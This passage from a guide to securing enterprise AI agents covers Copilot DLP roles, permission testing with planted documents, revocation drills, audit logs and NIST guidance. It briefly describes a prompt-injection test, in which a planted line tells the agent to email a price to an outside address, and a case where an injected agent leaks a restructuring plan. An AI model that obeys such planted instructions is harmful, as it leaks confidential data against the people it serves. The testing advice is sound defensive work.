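Both firms benefit when companies worry about permissions, and neither survey measured how often an agent disclosed something it shouldn't have. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government body with no product to sell, describes similar habits in *Back to the Future*, a post that draws on public comments and talks with industry. NIST says that people commonly give agents their own passwords and other credentials, and that companies give agents overly broad access, but it offers no percentages.

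A company can get a more useful figure about itself by timing how long it takes to list everyone who can open a particular file, such as the salary table, including those with access through groups and links.

### Who may change a rule and who may read the answers

An administrator can write rules for an agent without reading employees' conversations with it. Those conversations can contain salaries, complaints and the names of people about to lose their jobs, so anyone who can read all of them has access to much of the information the rules protect.

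Microsoft lists nine roles and role groups whose members may create or edit a DLP policy for Copilot. One of them, Purview Data Security AI Admin, can edit these policies but can't read prompts and responses. Reading those requires a separate role, Content Explorer Content Viewer.

In the example company, the compliance officer could have the editing role, and one investigator in the security team could have the viewing role. The investigator then couldn't turn off a rule to help a friend, and the compliance officer couldn't browse the finance chief's conversations. Splitting the roles makes it slower to tune the rules, because the compliance officer can see that a rule fired 200 times but needs the investigator to find out whether the alarms were justified. The separation disappears if one person has both roles. It also protects little against a Global Administrator, who manages every part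 of Microsoft's identity service and could probably obtain whichever role they lack. Microsoft recommends having as few Global Administrators as possible.

### Central and local control

Central administrators manage Microsoft's data loss prevention (DLP) policies for Copilot. They can apply a policy to particular users and groups, but the policies don't support administrative units, the divisions of a company that Microsoft otherwise lets local administrators manage. An HR department therefore can't run its own Copilot policy for its staff and has to ask the central team for every change.

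An organisation can let site administrators control Restricted Content Discovery, the setting that hides a site from Copilot's search. Microsoft's *SharePoint Advanced Management* (2026), a notice from March, describes a preview in which they can switch the restriction on or off for their site and must give a reason when they do. This delegation is off by default, and a central administrator can enable it only for the whole organisation, so a company can't give the choice to HR and withhold it from marketing.

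Central teams tend to get the details wrong. They may not know that a restructuring plan exists until it leaks, and they may hide an entire HR site when only one folder is sensitive. They are also slow, and employees who wait a week for access may start pasting files into another agent.

Local administrators know what is on their sites but have less reason to care about the rest of the company. The person who decides whether to restrict a site may also be the one who shared it with everybody. Departments may use "Confidential" to mean different things. Requiring a reason is weaker than requiring approval, since users can enter something as vague as "needed for project" without anyone having to review it.

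The central team could reasonably set a minimum that local administrators can tighten but not loosen. The site setting doesn't enforce this, because site administrators can also switch the restriction off. The central team would have to read the reasons and check the sites that no longer have the restriction.

### Letting AI decide who should see what

Valente and Zalewski propose a way to give a central system local knowledge. In *Beyond Zero*, AI builds and maintains what they call an "Enterprise Security World Model", with three kinds of information:

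- who each person or agent is, including job, seniority and the human who controls the agent
- what each document contains and how sensitive it is
- how people work, including their current assignments and what they have used and shared in the past

The AI prepares most of this in advance because working it out while somebody waits for a file to open would take too long. Fixed policies set a minimum level of protection. A reasoning system then examines each action and can allow it, deny it or issue a challenge, such as asking the person to explain, touch a security key or get a manager's approval. If the risk looks serious, the system can remove some or all of the person's access.

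This would suit the example company when the payroll clerk changes jobs. The system could read the clerk's new assignment in the HR records and start challenging the clerk's requests for the salary table, even if nobody had updated the permission list.

*Beyond Zero* sets out a vision but reports no measurements, so readers can't tell how often such a system would be wrong. It also says little about the risks of the model itself. The AI learns from how people have shared files in the past, so if a company has left its salary table open for five years and many people have looked at it, the AI may treat this as normal. The model would also be very sensitive, because a list of the people working on "restructuring, northern region" gives away much of the plan. The system may also watch individuals closely. In one of the paper's scenarios, it detects that an administrator is looking up basic questions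 in another window and treats this as a sign of risk.

Mistakes could also be hard to challenge. Valente and Zalewski expect the system to pass only a tiny percentage of decisions to restrict a person's access to a human and to make the rest itself. OpenAI is more cautious and recommends that automatic responses be limited steps that people have approved beforehand, and that people judge serious or ambiguous incidents. A company could start by letting the AI suggest labels and permission changes, with the document owner approving anything that gives more people access.

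### Simulation

A new rule can block far more work than its author expected, so administrators usually test it before enforcing it. During the test, the software records what the rule would have blocked but doesn't block anything.

Microsoft provides a ready-made DLP policy for Copilot that starts in this mode. It covers all users and checks their prompts for dozens of kinds of numbers, from credit card numbers to Polish identity numbers. When it finds one, it creates an alert but lets Copilot answer unless an administrator has switched the policy to enforcement. Its name begins "Default DLP policy - Protect sensitive", so an administrator could easily assume that it already blocks something. Microsoft advises administrators at least to turn on incident reports and send them to the security team.

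Simulation is good at revealing false alarms. If the rule fires 300 times in a fortnight and an investigator finds that most of the numbers it flagged were order references, the company can correct the rule before anyone complains. But simulation can't reveal leaks the rule misses, because they produce no alert. An administrator needs test questions with known answers to detect those leaks.

### A test with planted documents

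The administrator can invent some facts, put them in documents with different restrictions, and find out who can get them from the agent. The facts should be unusual, such as a price of 41.37 for a chair from a supplier that doesn't exist, so that the model can't guess them and a search of the logs will find them. They should also be boring, because something like a false plan for job cuts would cause panic if it leaked.

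Three documents and three test accounts are enough to start with. The expected results might be:

| Planted document | Manager account | Clerk account | Newcomer account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking guide, open to everybody | Full answer | Full answer | Full answer |
| Supplier's price list, open to manager and clerk | Full answer | Full answer | No sign that it exists |
| Office move, labelled "Highly Confidential", open to manager | A notice or link, but no content | No sign that it exists | No sign that it exists |

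The parking guide is there because an agent that refuses everything would otherwise pass.

The administrator then writes a fixed set of questions for each document and asks them from every account. The questions should include a direct question, a request for a summary, a yes-or-no question, a request in another language, and an ordinary task that the document would help with. The manager should ask some of them in a channel that the newcomer can read. The test should cover each application where people use the agent. Microsoft has introduced one standard message for policy restrictions across Copilot in Teams, Outlook on the web, Edge and elsewhere, which helps a tester tell a blocked document from one that Copilot failed to find.

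OpenAI also recommends testing the agent by putting malicious instructions in retrieved content. The administrator could add a line to the price list telling the agent to email the price to an outside address the company controls, then check whether anything arrives.

One clean run proves little when protection depends on the model's judgement. Suppose the administrator asks the same question *n* times and the agent never leaks. The highest leak rate *p* that is still reasonably compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, satisfies

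(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

If the runs are independent, *p* could still be 45% after five clean runs, almost 10% after 30 and about 3% after 100. A permission check needs far fewer repetitions because it should give the same result every time, so the administrator would do better to look for routes that bypass it.

The company should repeat the test when it changes a rule, a model or a tool. Afterwards it should delete the planted documents and any notes the agent has made from them, so that nobody later mistakes their contents for real information.

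### A timed revocation drill

Administrators can use the same documents to measure how long a revocation takes to work. At 9:00, the administrator removes the clerk account from the price list's permission list. Using the clerk account, a script then requests the price every five minutes, both in a new chat and in one where the agent has already given it. The clerk should also have a scheduled report that includes the price, because agents often continue old work after permissions change. The script also requests the price using the manager account, to check that the agent still helps people who have kept their access.

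If the price last appears at 13:55, the delay was about five hours. The script should keep running for at least the longest delay the supplier documents, because an agent may refuse once and answer the next time.

A separate drill covers an agent that has gone wrong. OpenAI stresses that stopping the agent's work and revoking its authority are different operations, so the security team should practise both and time them from the first report until no more data goes out. OpenAI recommends such drills, including one with an attempted transfer of sensitive data, before a company gives agents broad autonomy. A drill on a Friday evening is useful because the person who knows how to stop the agent may have gone home.

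### What the audit log has to record

Suppose the analyst turns out to know that the northern sales office will close. The security team needs to establish whether an agent disclosed this, and how:

| What the team needs to find out | What the log must record |
|---|---|
| Who started the work | The person, the agent and the task, each identified separately |
| What the model had read | Every document, memory note and tool result in its context, with versions |
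| Why the software allowed it | The rules and permissions in force at the time, the result of each check, and any approval |
| Who could have learned it | The destination, and everybody with access to it on delivery |
| Whether it got out | The result of the action as well as the attempt |

OpenAI's minimum list for agent logs covers most of this, but it omits the audience and the versions of documents and permissions. Without a record of the permissions in force at the time, the team can't tell whether the agent broke a rule or the rule itself was wrong.

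Many logs fail on the first row. OpenID Foundation (2026) warns that when an agent signs in with a person's credentials, every log shows the agent's actions as that person's. If the HR director's agent sends the plan to the analyst after a prompt injection, the log will show that the director sent it. The Foundation's members report that private equity firms use AI assistants with SharePoint and email under a person's credentials. *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (Coalition for Secure AI, 2026), guidance from an industry group, recommends giving each agent a short-lived, unique identity tied to evidence such as a signature of its current code and model. The log can then show which agent acted and which version of it was running.

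A complete log would contain another copy of the company's confidential information. OpenAI advises keeping references and decisions while removing or protecting sensitive text. But if the log holds only a reference to the restructuring plan, the team can't tell whether the agent's answer revealed the closure or only quoted the date. The company could keep encrypted copies of the answers for a limited time and open them only to an investigator whose reason is recorded.

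### After a leak

OpenAI divides the response into four stages: stop, contain, recover and learn. In the analyst's case, the security team stops the agent's running tasks and withdraws the narrowest permission that caused the problem, so other employees can continue working. It then uses the log to find everybody who could have seen the answer, and checks whether the closure is also in the agent's memory or scheduled reports.

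The HR director, who owns the document, judges the harm and may bring the announcement forward, since the disclosure to the analyst can't be undone. If personal data leaked, the compliance officer works out whether the company has to notify anybody. Finally, the HR director corrects the permission list and the administrator adds the analyst's question to the fixed test set.

### Official guidance

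American government guidance on these matters is still incomplete. In February 2026, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a NIST project on how existing identity standards could apply to agents. The project would cover delegation from a person to an agent, logging, and tracking where an agent's data came from. Galluzzo (2026) said in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session in November, that the proposal had drawn more than 600 formal responses.

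NIST plans a practical demonstration and eventually a guide with example set-ups. *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), lists the project as still collecting comments. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which the centre now writes instead of "AI".) NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting access tokens in September and published the post *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) in October.

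*Back to the Future* gives the most specific advice so far. NIST advises companies to give agents their own identities and short-lived, narrow credentials, and not to rely too heavily on human approval. People who approve requests all day develop "consent fatigue" and click "allow" without reading. An HR director who gets 30 such requests in a morning is unlikely to notice the one that sends the plan to a lawyer, so companies should reserve approvals for the few actions where they matter.

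Booth and colleagues also asked how a company can tell whether a user is authorised to see an answer that an agent has combined from several sources, as with the severance bill. NIST hasn't yet published an answer. The proposal excludes retrieval-augmented generation, so the eventual guide may not cover the simplest kind of company assistant, which only searches documents and answers questions about them.
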